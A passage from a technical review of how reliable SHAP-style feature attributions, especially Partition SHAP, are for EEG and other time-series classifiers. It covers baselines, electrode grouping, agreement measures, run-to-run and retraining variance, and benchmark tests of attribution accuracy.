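The study's clearest practical lesson concerns uneven segments. The quality tests rank single samples, so each sample needs a number. One option is to give every sample its segment's full attribution. The correction that the researchers propose divides the attribution by the segment's length:

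| Segment | Attribution | Per sample, uncorrected | Per sample, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 samples | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| 10 samples | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The correction reverses the ranking and makes the sample values add up to the segment's attribution again. Without it, the values for the long segment add up to 40. Partition SHAP already makes this correction when it shares leftover credit equally.

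The correction improved the scores in most cases, especially for the eye movement and star data, where segment lengths were most uneven. It changed almost nothing when segments were equal in length. Some of the improvement arises because the tests replace a fixed share of the samples at each step, which favours a ranking by effect per sample.

EEG analysts face the same choice when they compare brain regions. If eight frontal electrodes have a total credit of 0.40 and two occipital electrodes have 0.20, the frontal region has more credit overall but half as much per electrode. Both comparisons are valid but measure different things, so analysts should label charts as showing total or per-electrode credit.

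### Quality tests that disagree

Papadeas and colleagues used two families of tests. InterpretTime replaces samples with random noise or with averages, and uses only positive attributions. AUC Difference ranks samples by absolute attribution and replaces them with the average recording of another class, the one least like the predicted class according to the model. It then subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score.

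For MiniRocket on the gun data, the average baseline scored better on AUC Difference, while zeros scored better on InterpretTime. The researchers traced the conflict to a failure of InterpretTime. The test assumes that accuracy falls as more of a recording is corrupted, but with the average baseline, accuracy dipped slightly and then rose again. On the weightlifting data, the baseline that scored better on InterpretTime depended on the replacement values. For ResNet on the star data, zeros scored better when the researchers replaced samples with the global mean, and the average scored better when they used a local mean.

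So the test has its own baseline problem: its replacement values can produce inputs as strange as the explainer's, and an explanation may score well only because the test and the explainer use similar values. InterpretTime addresses this by adding noise during training, so that the network learns to cope with corrupted inputs. Papadeas and colleagues left this step out because it reduced the accuracy of their other classifiers, and they suspect that the test is reliable only for neural networks trained with the added noise.

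### Zeros, averages and straight lines

Across the five datasets, baselines of zeros and averages usually performed about equally well. In the few cases with a substantial difference, the researchers judged the average better overall. In preliminary runs, a baseline of several randomly chosen training examples did slightly better than either but took much more computation.

This comparison does not apply well to ongoing EEG. Gesture recordings start at the same point in the movement, so their average still looks like a gesture. EEG windows usually start at an arbitrary point in the brain's rhythms, so their peaks and troughs mostly cancel when averaged. If a typical voltage is 50 microvolts, the average of 1,000 independent windows is typically about 1.6 microvolts from zero, which makes the average baseline almost the same as the zero baseline. If each window is aligned with a stimulus,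 however, the average retains the brain's typical response to it.

In *ShapeX*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested another baseline, which replaces the masked segment with a straight line between the values at its two ends. This avoids the sudden jumps that zeros create, so it would remove the false attributions in the earlier example of a detector that responds to upward jumps.

They measured the benefit on heart recordings labeled with the part of each heartbeat that doctors use for diagnosis. A combined score for precision and completeness, with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.7085 with zeros to 0.7225 with straight lines. Precision rose more, from 0.7739 to 0.8399. These scores are valid only if the classifier relies on the same part of the heartbeat as doctors do.

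The choice of segments mattered far more in this study. ShapeX learns a few short patterns that help predict the class, then cuts the recording where those patterns occur. When the researchers changed only the method for learning the patterns, the combined score fell from 0.7228 to 0.4723. Switching to equal-length segments also made the explanations worse on two other real datasets.

This result need not contradict the finding that equal lengths are good enough, because the two studies tested different alternatives. The algorithms in the first study detect changes in the signal without using class labels, and those changes may not matter to the classifier. ShapeX finds patterns that distinguish the classes, but it needs a separate training run and has several settings that the user may have to tune for each dataset, all of which could affect stability. For EEG, equal lengths are a reasonable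 starting point, but if the detector responds to brief events such as epileptic spikes, the analyst should check whether moving the segment boundaries changes the result.

### Ways to group electrodes

The image experiments assume that neighbouring pixels of similar colour probably deserve similar attributions. There is much less reason to expect this of neighbouring electrodes, because a detector may subtract one electrode's signal from the other's, which gives the two opposite attributions.

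The fitted tree's main advantage is its speed, which also matters less if each channel is one indivisible block, because the default budget is then enough to finish a balanced tree. The analyst still has to decide which channels to group together, and researchers have done this in several ways.

Channels can be grouped by position or anatomy. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) sorts about 60 electrodes into frontal, central, temporal, parietal and occipital regions. *Hierarchical organization of brain functional network during visual task* (2011) assigns 235 channels to Brodmann areas, a standard map of the cortex. Such groups are easy to explain and stay the same for every recording, but they rely on electrode position, and volume conduction mixes signals across their borders.

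**Similarity of the signals.** *Robust Functional Ward's Linkages with Applications in EEG data Clustering* (2025) clusters 194 channels into four groups by their frequency spectra. The method merges clusters step by step, so it produces a tree that Partition SHAP could use. But channels with similar spectra can carry unrelated signals, such as two unrelated rhythms of 10 cycles per second, and masking one then removes information that the other doesn't contain. The paper also clusters each minute separately, and a tree built this way could differ between two minutes of the same recording.

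**Networks.** The 2011 study also grouped channels that were active together into communities and compared these with the anatomical groups. *Efficient Interpretation of Deep Learning Models Using Graph Structure* (2018) uses communities in a graph of brain features to explain a model of autism. It calculates Shapley values within each community separately, assuming that communities do not interact, which Owen values do not require.

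**Surgical placement.** Electrodes inside the skull come in strips and grids, which *The intrinsic value of HFO features as a biomarker of epileptic activity* (2015) treats as one natural way to group channels. Channels can also be grouped by whether they lie in the area where doctors believe the seizures start. This second grouping is useful for measuring how much a detector relies on that area as a whole, but it would be a bad default because it builds into the tree a clinical conclusion that an analyst might want the attributions to test independently.

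Many EEG studies group channels only after computing the attributions. *EEG-Xplain* groups them into regions this way, and *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) summarises attributions from depression detectors by region and frequency band. Grouping afterwards makes the chart easier to read, but the resulting sums lack the protections described earlier for a block's total.

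A search of arXiv found no study that varies the feature tree for the same model on EEG, MEG or intracranial recordings. The search did not cover medical databases, so a clinical journal may contain one. An analyst could build one tree from channel positions, one from correlations between channels and one at random, then check whether the same channels rank highest under all three. With 23 whole channels and balanced trees, running Partition SHAP to completion on all three would take fewer than 1,200 model evaluations per window in total.

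## Experiments that repeat the explanation or retrain the model

The choice of agreement measure can change whether two explanations appear to rank the same channels highest.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of attributions, $\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi_i')^2}$. It depends on how much the attributions change, whether or not their ranking does.

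Spearman's rank correlation uses only the ranking. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of input $i$, and no inputs tie, then for $n$ inputs

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

Top-$k$ overlap is the number of inputs ranked in the top $k$ in both explanations, divided by the number ranked in the top $k$ in at least one.

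Suppose three explanations of the same recording give eight channels these attributions:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Explanation 2 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Explanation 3 | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.200 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The measures disagree about which of the other two is closer to explanation 1:

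| Compared with explanation 1 | Distance | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 2 | 0.004 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Explanation 3 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |

Explanation 2 has almost the same numbers but a completely different top two, because the four leading channels are nearly tied. Explanation 3 doubles every number and keeps the ranking.

With thousands of inputs, rank correlation mostly reflects the order of inputs that no one interprets. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) altered images slightly, kept the cases where the predicted class stayed the same, and compared the attributions before and after. For GradCAM on ImageNet photographs, the rank correlation across 150,528 values was 0.93, but the top-100 overlap was only 0.31, meaning the two top-100 sets shared about 48 values. The paper reports the correlation as 0.97 because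 it rescales the measure so that unrelated rankings score 0.5. The same rescaling turns a correlation of 0.21 for Integrated Gradients into 0.60.

### Separating the explainer from the model

Hwang and colleagues compared variation from the explainer with variation from the model. They used two random seeds, numbers that fix a program's random choices. The model seed controlled model training, and the explainer seed controlled which 100 rows of training data served as the baseline. They explained one model with five different baseline samples, then trained five models and explained each with the same explainer seed. Five explanations make ten pairs, so each person in the data contributed ten comparisons from each source of variation.

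The models were decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. The researchers explained them with Kernel SHAP and with Permutation SHAP, which averages each feature's effect over a sample of orders. The following results are for one of the neural networks, called FT-Transformer, explained by Kernel SHAP with different baseline samples:

| Dataset | People | Features | Pairs with different top threes | Pairs with a different top feature |
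|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Incomes in Virginia | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanation more than resampling the baseline did, but on the two large ones, resampling changed it more. This is likely because retrained models differ less when the training set is large, while a baseline of 100 rows is equally noisy whatever the size of the dataset.

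A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several models' explanations varied at least as much for confident predictions as for uncertain ones. The researchers suggest that the attributions in these cases are small and close together, so a little noise changes their ranking.

They also tested a dataset with 278 features, mostly measurements from heart recordings. The top three features differed in 78% to 84% of pairs, and the top feature differed in 34% to 38%. Of the five datasets, this one is closest to EEG in its number of features. But it also differs from the others in size and in how the researchers ran Kernel SHAP, so the number of features may not be the cause of these disagreements.

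### What the null models show

Some agreement arises by chance. If two explanations rank 23 channels at random, their top tens share 4.3 channels on average. A null model generates artificial explanations that provide a reference level for judging the real ones.

For rankings, Hwang and colleagues used the Mallows model, which starts from one shared ranking and shuffles it slightly. Each pair of features whose order is reversed multiplies a ranking's probability by a factor $q$ below 1. With three features and $q=0.4$, the original order has a probability of 46%, and each of the two orders with one reversed pair has 18%. They drew many pairs of shuffled rankings with $q$ at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, averaged the disagreement between paired rankings for each $q$, and used the lowest average as a threshold. For distances, they divided a total credit of 0.4 randomly among the features, with the top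 third of features expected to get 60% to 80% of it.

By these standards, the distance between attributions almost never exceeded its threshold, while disagreement between the top three features often exceeded its own. They therefore warn that distance can hide changes in the ranking, but the two thresholds are not equally strict. Disagreement between top threes is 1 minus their overlap, so replacing even one feature gives 0.5, which exceeds the threshold of about 0.3. With ten features, the formula for the distance threshold gives about 0.125, but on Give Me Some Credit, explanations with 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 from the explanation that used all the training data.

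Rankings also often exceed the threshold under the null model. With $q=0.3$, two shuffled rankings have different top threes 57% of the time, more often than in any of the four datasets in the table. The percentages therefore do not show that SHAP is less stable than the null model. They are still informative, because someone who reran an explanation on Give Me Some Credit would find a different top feature 43% of the time.

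The rejected loan applicant from the introduction is an extreme case. No two of her five explanations had the same top three features, and the null model produces rankings that disagree this much only 0.2% of the time. For the median applicant in German Credit, this figure is 68%, and three features each make the top three in at least four of the five runs.

### Why Kernel SHAP varies between runs

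Kernel SHAP runs the model on many combinations of kept and masked inputs, then fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, in *Shaping Up SHAP*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2024, trace its variation to how it picks the combinations. They sort these into layers. Layer 1 keeps only one input or masks only one, layer 2 keeps or masks two, and so on. Combinations in low layers get the most weight in the regression. With 15 inputs and a budget of 1,200, Kernel SHAP evaluates the first two layers fully and samples from all the rest:

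| Layer | Combinations | Kernel SHAP evaluates | The proposed method evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | all 30 | all 30 |
| 2 | 210 | all 210 | all 210 |
| 3 | 910 | 960 at random from layers 3 to 7 | all 910 |
| 4 | 2,730 | | 50 at random |
| 5 to 7 | 28,886 | | none |

The proposed method fills each layer before it starts the next. A budget of 30, 240 or 1,150 completes a layer exactly, so nothing random remains. In one example with ordinary Kernel SHAP, the researchers explained the same prediction 20 times and listed the four features each run selected. Of the features that appeared in any run, 74% appeared in all 20. With complete layers, the figure was 100%.

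Using complete layers makes the explanation repeatable but not necessarily accurate. Kelodjou and colleagues suggest using layer 1 alone for speed. Each feature's attribution is then the average of how much the model's output rises when only that feature is unmasked and how much it falls when only that feature is masked, plus the same correction for every feature so that the attributions add up to the correct total. Across five datasets and three types of model, these attributions mostly ranked the features much as exact SHAP values did, but their sizes matched less reliably. For a random forest on credit card data, the sizes were on average barely more accurate than giving every feature the same value.

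Neighbouring electrodes could cause a worse failure. Suppose a detector outputs 1 when it has at least one of channels A and B and at least one of C and D, and it ignores a fifth channel, E. No channel alone produces a 1, and removing any one channel from the complete recording doesn't change the output. Layer 1 therefore gives all five channels 0.20 in every run. The correct Shapley values are 0.25 for each of the first four and 0 for E.

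A different remedy keeps the random sampling but makes it less noisy. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found that Kernel SHAP's error was mostly random variation, not consistent bias. It reduced this variation by pairing each sampled combination of inputs with its opposite, which masks the inputs the first one keeps.

Neither remedy helps with the baseline sample, and Hwang and colleagues' results show how much that sample can matter. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, so their budget covered all 1,024 combinations, and the differences in top features must come from the baseline samples. For German Credit, the budget covered 1,024 of 65,536 combinations. When the researchers removed the randomness of baseline sampling by using all the training data, the neural networks' top three features still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs. The differences disappeared for Diabetes, where the budget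 also covered every combination.

A larger baseline sample reduces the noise slowly. Each masked output is an average over the sampled rows, so its random error shrinks with the square root of their number, and using 16 times as many rows cuts it to about a quarter. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 to 1,600 rows lowered the share of pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19%. A baseline of cluster centres is steadier, but for a decision tree it gave a different top three than the full training data did in 89% of cases, compared with 6% for random rows.

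### Models that differ only in training

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) showed that deep networks trained with different random choices can have different attributions even where their predictions match. This fits the proof that models' closeness on real recordings does not limit how far their marginal attributions can differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measured how much SHAP attributions differ between accurate models, using 93,510 comparisons across 24 tabular datasets. The average correlation between neural networks was 0.55, lower than between linear models or between tree-based models.

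Speech is a closer comparison for EEG because it also consists of thousands of strongly correlated samples. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one pretrained speech network with nine different seeds. The tasks were to recognise the speaker, the speaker's gender, or a spoken command, and accuracy was at least 99% on each. The researchers then measured what share of the top 20% of inputs in each explanation two models had in common. Shuffled attributions, their null model, would share about 20% of these inputs.

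Most combinations of method and input shared less than 60%. LIME was often barely above the shuffled level when explaining short slices of sound. Integrated Gradients did best but stayed below 50% on most tasks. Summing the fine-grained attributions within each word did not help. Masking whole words from the start helped on the command tasks, which depend on particular words, but not on recognising the speaker or their gender.

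These results support masking each EEG channel as one block instead of adding up the attributions for its individual voltages afterwards. But Shen and colleagues did not test SHAP, and they assumed that models with the same accuracy use similar features. A network can recognise a voice from almost any part of a sentence, so two networks may use different parts, in which case their attributions should disagree. Masking whole channels can make attributions less noisy, but two detectors may still rely on different electrodes.

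### Combining explanations from many models

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, propose reporting a distribution of attributions. They draw a random sample of the training data with replacement, which is called a bootstrap sample, and train a model on it. They compute SHAP values for the cases left out of the sample and add up their absolute values for each feature. Repeating this gives each feature a distribution of totals. The RoSHAP score is

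$$(1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s},$$

where $P_0$ is the share of models in which the feature's total is zero, $m$ is the median of the nonzero totals and $s$ is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature scores highly if most models use it, its attributions are large, and they vary little.

The researchers tested the score on simulated data with 600 cases and 1,000 features, ten of which were informative. With 1,000 refitted models, eight of the ten ranked in the top 12, and the lowest ranked 85th. With ten refitted models, eight ranked in the top ten, but the lowest ranked 317th. A single SHAP run ranked four informative features in the top four but gave the most informative one a score of zero, because that model happened not to use it.

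This comparison doesn't show whether the formula itself helps, because the researchers did not test it against a plain average over the same refitted models. They also argue that ten models can be enough because a feature's totals are roughly normally distributed. Their proof assumes that the attributions for different cases vary independently, but all the cases in one run share a model. If that model ignores a feature, the feature's attribution is zero in every case. One of the informative features had a total of exactly zero in 37% of the models.

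The simulation also had no features that were near-copies of each other, and such features can make the score misleading. Suppose half of the refitted detectors use electrode A and the other half use its neighbour B instead. Whichever one they use has a total of 1, and a third electrode, C, always has a total near 0.4.

| | Share of zeros | Median of nonzero totals | Standard deviation | RoSHAP score |
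|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 3.2 |
| A and B as one block | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |

C ranks above both A and B, although every detector relies more on one of them than on C. Scoring A and B together as a block corrects the ranking.

Averaging explanations across models can also produce one that describes none of them. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) rebuilt a published procedure for finding biomarker genes and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the data. Averaging the attributions gave a list of 50 top genes. No model had more than 23 of them in its own top 50, and none of them made the top 50 of all 20 models. If a hospital uses one detector, an average over 20 others may therefore describe it badly. The average is more useful for finding which channels a training procedure tends to favour.

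### Repeat-run tests for Partition SHAP

Partition SHAP itself uses almost no randomness, so with a fixed baseline it passes a repeat-run test even if its attributions are wrong. SHAP's documentation for the Partition explainer doesn't list a seed among its settings.

Repeated runs can agree even when the baseline is a random sample. By default, SHAP's Partition masker keeps at most 100 background rows. The library's sampling function uses a default seed of 0, according to SHAP's page on the function, so each run draws the same 100 rows from the same data. To learn how much the sample matters, the analyst has to draw several samples with different seeds and pass each one to the masker. The masker can also build its tree from the background data, in which case a new sample may change the tree. Supplying a fixed tree separates the effect of the sample from the effect of the tree.

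More informative tests change one thing at a time:

| What to change | How | What to do if the ranking changes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline sample | Draw five samples of 100 recordings | Use more recordings |
| Tree | Use trees based on position, on correlation and on chance | Report larger blocks that all the trees contain |
| Budget | Double it until the attributions settle | Finish the tree or use fewer blocks |
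| Trained model | Retrain with five seeds | Test each model directly by changing the channel |

If the tree is complete, a larger budget changes nothing, so the budget test is unnecessary for 23 whole channels. Each explanation then takes 396 masks, or 39,600 model runs with 100 background recordings. The original explanation, plus one for each of four more baseline samples, two more trees and four more models, makes 11 explanations, or about 436,000 model runs per window.

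Changing one thing at a time can miss combined effects. For example, two detectors might agree under one baseline sample and disagree under another. Testing every combination of five baseline samples, three trees and five models takes 75 explanations and about 3 million model runs, which may be feasible for a few windows.

The measure of agreement should suit the claim. Researchers who name the three most important channels should report how often the top three change. If they claim instead that the detector relies on the back of the head, they should compare the totals for that region, provided the region is a block in every tree.

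## Tests of attribution accuracy on EEG and similar signals

Researchers need a known answer to detect an error that all explanations share, because comparing the explanations with one another cannot reveal it. They can plant the informative signal in the data, or remove an input and measure how the model's output changes. Most such tests on EEG have covered gradient-based methods, which trace a network's output back through its layers to the input, so the results are only indirect evidence about Partition SHAP.

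### Simulated EEG

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, placed artificial signals at chosen points in a detailed model of the head and calculated the resulting voltages at 62 scalp electrodes. They added background activity from other points in the brain, plus sensor noise. Each recording lasted one second, with 250 samples per channel. A separate convolutional network learned each of three tasks:

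| Task | Classes | Accuracy, least noise | Accuracy, most noise | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: a brief wave that differs in time, sign or origin | 4 | 99.5% | 73.7% | 25% |
| Frequency: a burst in one of four frequency bands | 4 | 98.0% | 42.0% | 25% |
| Location: a source in the left or right hemisphere | 2 | 99.0% | 71.7% | 50% |

The researchers then compared twelve ways of producing a heatmap of important inputs. For timing and frequency, they scored each heatmap by the share of its total that fell in the period containing the planted signal. For location, they compared the heatmap with the signal's pattern across the scalp.

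A heatmap can score well without describing the network, for example by tracing large waves in the recording. The researchers therefore recomputed each explanation after randomising the network's weights, and again after randomising the labels. If a heatmap hardly changes when random numbers replace the learned weights, it cannot show what the network learned. They measured how similar the heatmaps were before and after, and treated similarity above 0.5 as a clear failure and between 0.3 and 0.5 as a milder one.

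| Method | Timing | Frequency | Location | Randomisation checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | Best | Best | Good | Passed |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Close second | Close second | Good | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Close second | Close second | Good | Passed |
| GradCAM | Poor | Poor | Among the best | Passed |
| Saliency | Good | Good | Good | Failed |
| Guided backpropagation | Good | Good | Poor | Failed |
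| GradCAM++ | Worst | Poor | Good | Failed |

Saliency, the most common method in the EEG studies the researchers reviewed, is the slope of the output with respect to each input. Gradient × input multiplies that slope by the input's value. DeepLift and LRP pass credit for the output back through the network layer by layer. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, where pooling has blurred the timing. Its accuracy on location fell quickly in the noisiest recordings. The researchers recommend DeepLift or LRP for general use.

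This result is mildly encouraging for Partition SHAP. In a linear model with a baseline of zeros, DeepLift, LRP and gradient × input all give each input its weight times its value, which is also its Shapley and Owen value, but the methods can differ in a nonlinear network.

A list of random numbers would also pass the randomisation checks, so passing them does not show that an attribution is accurate. The thresholds would also need adjusting for Partition SHAP. If the software stops splitting at 16 equal blocks, a heatmap contains only 16 different numbers, and the correlation between two unrelated heatmaps would be above 0.3 or below -0.3 about a quarter of the time.

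In the frequency task, the burst fills about half of the recording, so a random heatmap would get an accuracy score of about 0.5, close to the researchers' threshold of 0.55 for a sensitive method. The score also measures only whether the heatmap finds the time of the burst, not the frequency that distinguishes the classes.

The location task scores explanations against the pattern that the planted signal makes on the scalp. A good network may also use some electrodes as suppressors, and an accurate explanation would score lower for crediting them. GradCAM++ and ScoreCAM, a related method, matched the scalp pattern well even though their heatmaps changed little after randomisation, so a smooth patch in roughly the right place may be enough to score well.

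A network also doesn't have to use the planted signal in every recording. It could solve the location task using only the electrodes on the left side of the head, outputting "left" if they pick up a wave and "right" if they don't. For a recording with a wave on the right, an accurate explanation would give the right-hand electrodes no credit, and the test would count this as an error.

### Removing parts of real EEG

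In *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by measuring how trained networks responded to missing data. They used recordings of imagined movement, reactions to a computer's spelling errors, and drowsiness while driving, and tested two network designs on each. They compared seven gradient-based methods with random heatmaps.

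In their sensitivity test, they set a short stretch of one channel to zero, recorded the change in the output, and repeated this 100 times at random places. They then correlated these changes with the total attribution of each stretch. They also ran a deletion test, replacing the deleted samples with zeros.

Gradient × input, DeepLift, LRP and Integrated Gradients had median correlations between 0.4 and 1. In the deletion test, removing less than a tenth of the data lowered the probability of the predicted class below 0.2. Saliency, deconvolution and guided backpropagation had median correlations near zero and mostly did no better than random heatmaps.

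Part of this gap comes from the choice of test. A slope predicts the effect of a small change, but setting a large voltage to zero is a large change. The better methods multiply by the input's value or use a zero baseline, so they suit a test that replaces voltages with zeros. Partition SHAP with a zero baseline would have the same advantage.

Even the better methods failed on some recordings. For imagined movement, with the longest stretches, correlations ranged from 0.6 to 1 for one network and from 0.2 to 0.8 for the other. In one example, the two networks had similar heatmaps for the same recording, but deletion affected them differently. Deleting the highlighted samples (7% of the data) lowered the first network's probability for the predicted class from 0.5 to 0. For the second network, deleting the top-ranked channel raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.98, so that channel had counted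 against the prediction.

Cui and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test every explanation they intend to interpret and to publish the result beside the heatmap. They also suggest smoothing the heatmap and hiding weak values, then running the deletion test on what remains. This advice applies equally to Partition SHAP, and when the blocks are whole channels, the test needs only one extra model run per channel.

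### How the baseline changes a Shapley ranking

*Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification* (Kawai, Tachikawa and colleagues, 2022) estimated Shapley values by random sampling for networks that classify sleep stages, seizures and alcoholism. It used these estimates as the reference for judging Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

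Two sets of Shapley estimates agreed closely, with rank correlations from 0.95 to 0.99. Integrated Gradients attributions often differed from them. For one type of network, their rank correlation with the Shapley estimates was 0.82 for seizure windows, 0.29 for non-seizure windows and 0.26 for people with alcoholism.

The authors attribute the disagreement to an unsuitable baseline, and the design of this network supports them. It processes each electrode separately and adds up the results. In such a network, Integrated Gradients gives an electrode its present effect minus its effect when flat at zero. Shapley sampling, which normally takes stand-ins from other recordings, subtracts the electrode's average effect instead. Suppose a flat electrode has no effect:

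| Electrode | Effect now | Average effect | Attribution, zero baseline | Attribution, other recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both attributions are correct for their own baseline, but they rank the electrodes differently. If run to completion on this network, Partition SHAP would give the first set of values using zeros as the baseline and the second using other recordings. The low correlations are therefore evidence that attributions on real EEG are unstable across settings, but do not show that either method miscalculated.

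The Shapley estimates also required much more computation than Integrated Gradients. Kawai and colleagues counted 12.2 million sampling steps for 200 recordings with 61 electrodes, compared with 40,000 steps for Integrated Gradients.

### Partition SHAP on images with marked defects

In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) tested Partition SHAP and Kernel SHAP on photographs and tissue slides rather than brain recordings. They used both methods to explain networks that detect faults in manufactured objects or tumours in lymph nodes, and compared the attributions with outlines of the faults and tumours.

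The ranking score in the next table is the chance that a random point inside the outline ranks above a random point outside it. The other score is the share of credit that falls inside the outline. As a control, the researchers used a "centre map" that highlights the middle of every image.

| Images | Ranking, Partition SHAP | Ranking, Kernel SHAP | Ranking, centre map | Share inside, Partition SHAP | Share inside, Kernel SHAP |
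|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial faults (VisA) | 0.825 | 0.691 | 0.688 | 0.377 | 0.116 |
| Industrial faults (Real-IAD) | 0.874 | 0.839 | 0.671 | 0.745 | 0.243 |
| Tumours, cropped images | 0.697 | 0.662 | 0.681 | 0.244 | 0.148 |
| Tumours, whole slides | 0.736 | 0.778 | 0.564 | not given | not given |

Partition SHAP beat Kernel SHAP everywhere except on whole slides, where it was faster, taking 2.4 seconds per slide compared with 80. On cropped tumour images, its ranking was barely better than the centre map's, though it put 24% of its credit inside the tumours, compared with 8% for the centre map. A likely reason is that the software splits the image finely where it finds a strong effect and leaves large blocks elsewhere, so it can find part of a tumour but rank the rest of the image poorly.

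Much of this may not carry over to EEG, because a seizure can involve distant channels at once, whereas a scratch or a small tumour occupies one compact patch, which suits a tree of rectangles. As with other scores that compare an explanation with an outlined region, an accurate explanation may also be marked down for assigning importance to the area around a fault.

### Planted signals and suppressors

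Gjølbye and colleagues ran a second test, on brain scans with artificial lesions. Each scan contained three to five lesions, and a network with over 90% accuracy had to tell whether their shapes were compact or irregular. Every method placed most of its importance outside the lesions:

| Method | Share of importance outside the lesions |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 89% |
| GradientShap | 90% |
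| PatternLocal | 97% |
| LIME | 97% |

GradientShap estimates SHAP values from the network's gradients at randomly chosen points. LIME and PatternLocal gave one value to each patch of similar pixels, so any patch larger than a lesion spread credit beyond the lesion. Partition SHAP also spreads credit across any block it never splits. The scores may also be too harsh, because a network has to compare a lesion with the surrounding tissue to judge the lesion's shape.

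The lesion results are weak evidence about Kernel SHAP. The paper treats Kernel SHAP as a special case of LIME that its search for the best settings could have selected, but the search varied only the width of LIME's weighting function. No width reproduces Kernel SHAP's weights, which are largest when nearly all or nearly none of the inputs are masked.

*XAI-TRIS* (2023), an earlier benchmark the researchers also used, plants simple shapes in images and counts only the shapes' pixels as important. In some versions the background noise is smooth, which turns pixels outside the shapes into suppressors. The benchmark counts any credit given to those pixels as an error, even if the network relies on them.

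The same difficulty affects a much larger study, *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025). Siegel, Cole and colleagues trained networks on about 45,000 unaltered brain scans to predict measurements of single regions, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. Because brain regions tend to be large or small together, the researchers first subtracted the part of each measurement that other regions could predict. When they removed the target region from the scans, the networks' accuracy dropped to almost nothing, so they concluded that any credit outside the region was an error.

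Their check shows that the region is necessary, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the others. Suppose the caudate's volume is the sum of a local part and a part shared with the whole brain, and the target is the local part. The best model then measures the caudate and subtracts the shared part, which it estimates from other regions. Those regions, called suppressors, can't predict the target without the caudate, so removing it would make accuracy collapse, as the researchers observed. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that suppressors can cause a faithful method to highlight additional regions, but they don't apply this to their own targets.

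They found that LRP highlighted many unrelated regions, which seems to contradict its success on EEG. The results probably differ because the studies used different versions of LRP. The EEG studies used a simple rule that is equivalent or close to gradient × input, and gradient × input also did well on the brain scans. The versions that failed used rules developed for photographs. The brain-scan study did not test any masking-based SHAP method.

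*TempShap* (2026) reports a simpler successful test on time series. It planted two useful features in a forecasting task with eight features and 24 time steps, one at steps 8 to 11 and the other at steps 16 to 19. Three Shapley-type estimators ranked these two features highest, and the average timing of the credit they gave each feature was within one step of the truth. Credit spread evenly around the right moment would give the same average, but the plotted credit also peaked at the planted steps.

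### An experiment with known reliance

A better test of Partition SHAP would use simulated EEG and detectors written by hand, so that nobody has to guess what they rely on. Rashid and colleagues did this for images with their linear model, whose correct attributions are known exactly. For EEG, four simple detectors would cover most of the problems described so far:

| Detector | What it relies on | Error the test could expose |
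|---|---|---|
| Adds up the amplitudes of four channels | Those four channels | The software stops too early |
| Responds to channel C together with A or B | C, and A and B equally | The tree separates A from B |
| Subtracts a noise channel from a signal channel | Both channels | A reader takes the noise channel for a source of information |
| Responds to sudden upward jumps | Jumps, wherever they occur | The baseline creates jumps |

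The head model from the simulated-EEG study could supply realistic mixing between electrodes. A simpler first version could use *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), free software that plants features in artificial time series, records where they are and scores the attributions.

Cutting each of 16 channels into eight segments gives 128 blocks, and a balanced tree over them takes 10,924 evaluations to complete. The experiment could compare budgets of 500, 2,000 and 10,924 evaluations on three balanced trees, which group blocks by position, by correlation and at random. Completing all three trees for 200 recordings would take about 6.6 million evaluations with a zero baseline, which requires little compute for such simple detectors.

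The results should report two errors separately. The first is the distance between an attribution and the exact Owen value for the same tree, which measures the effect of stopping early. The second is the distance between that Owen value and the detector's known behaviour, which measures the effect of the tree and the baseline.

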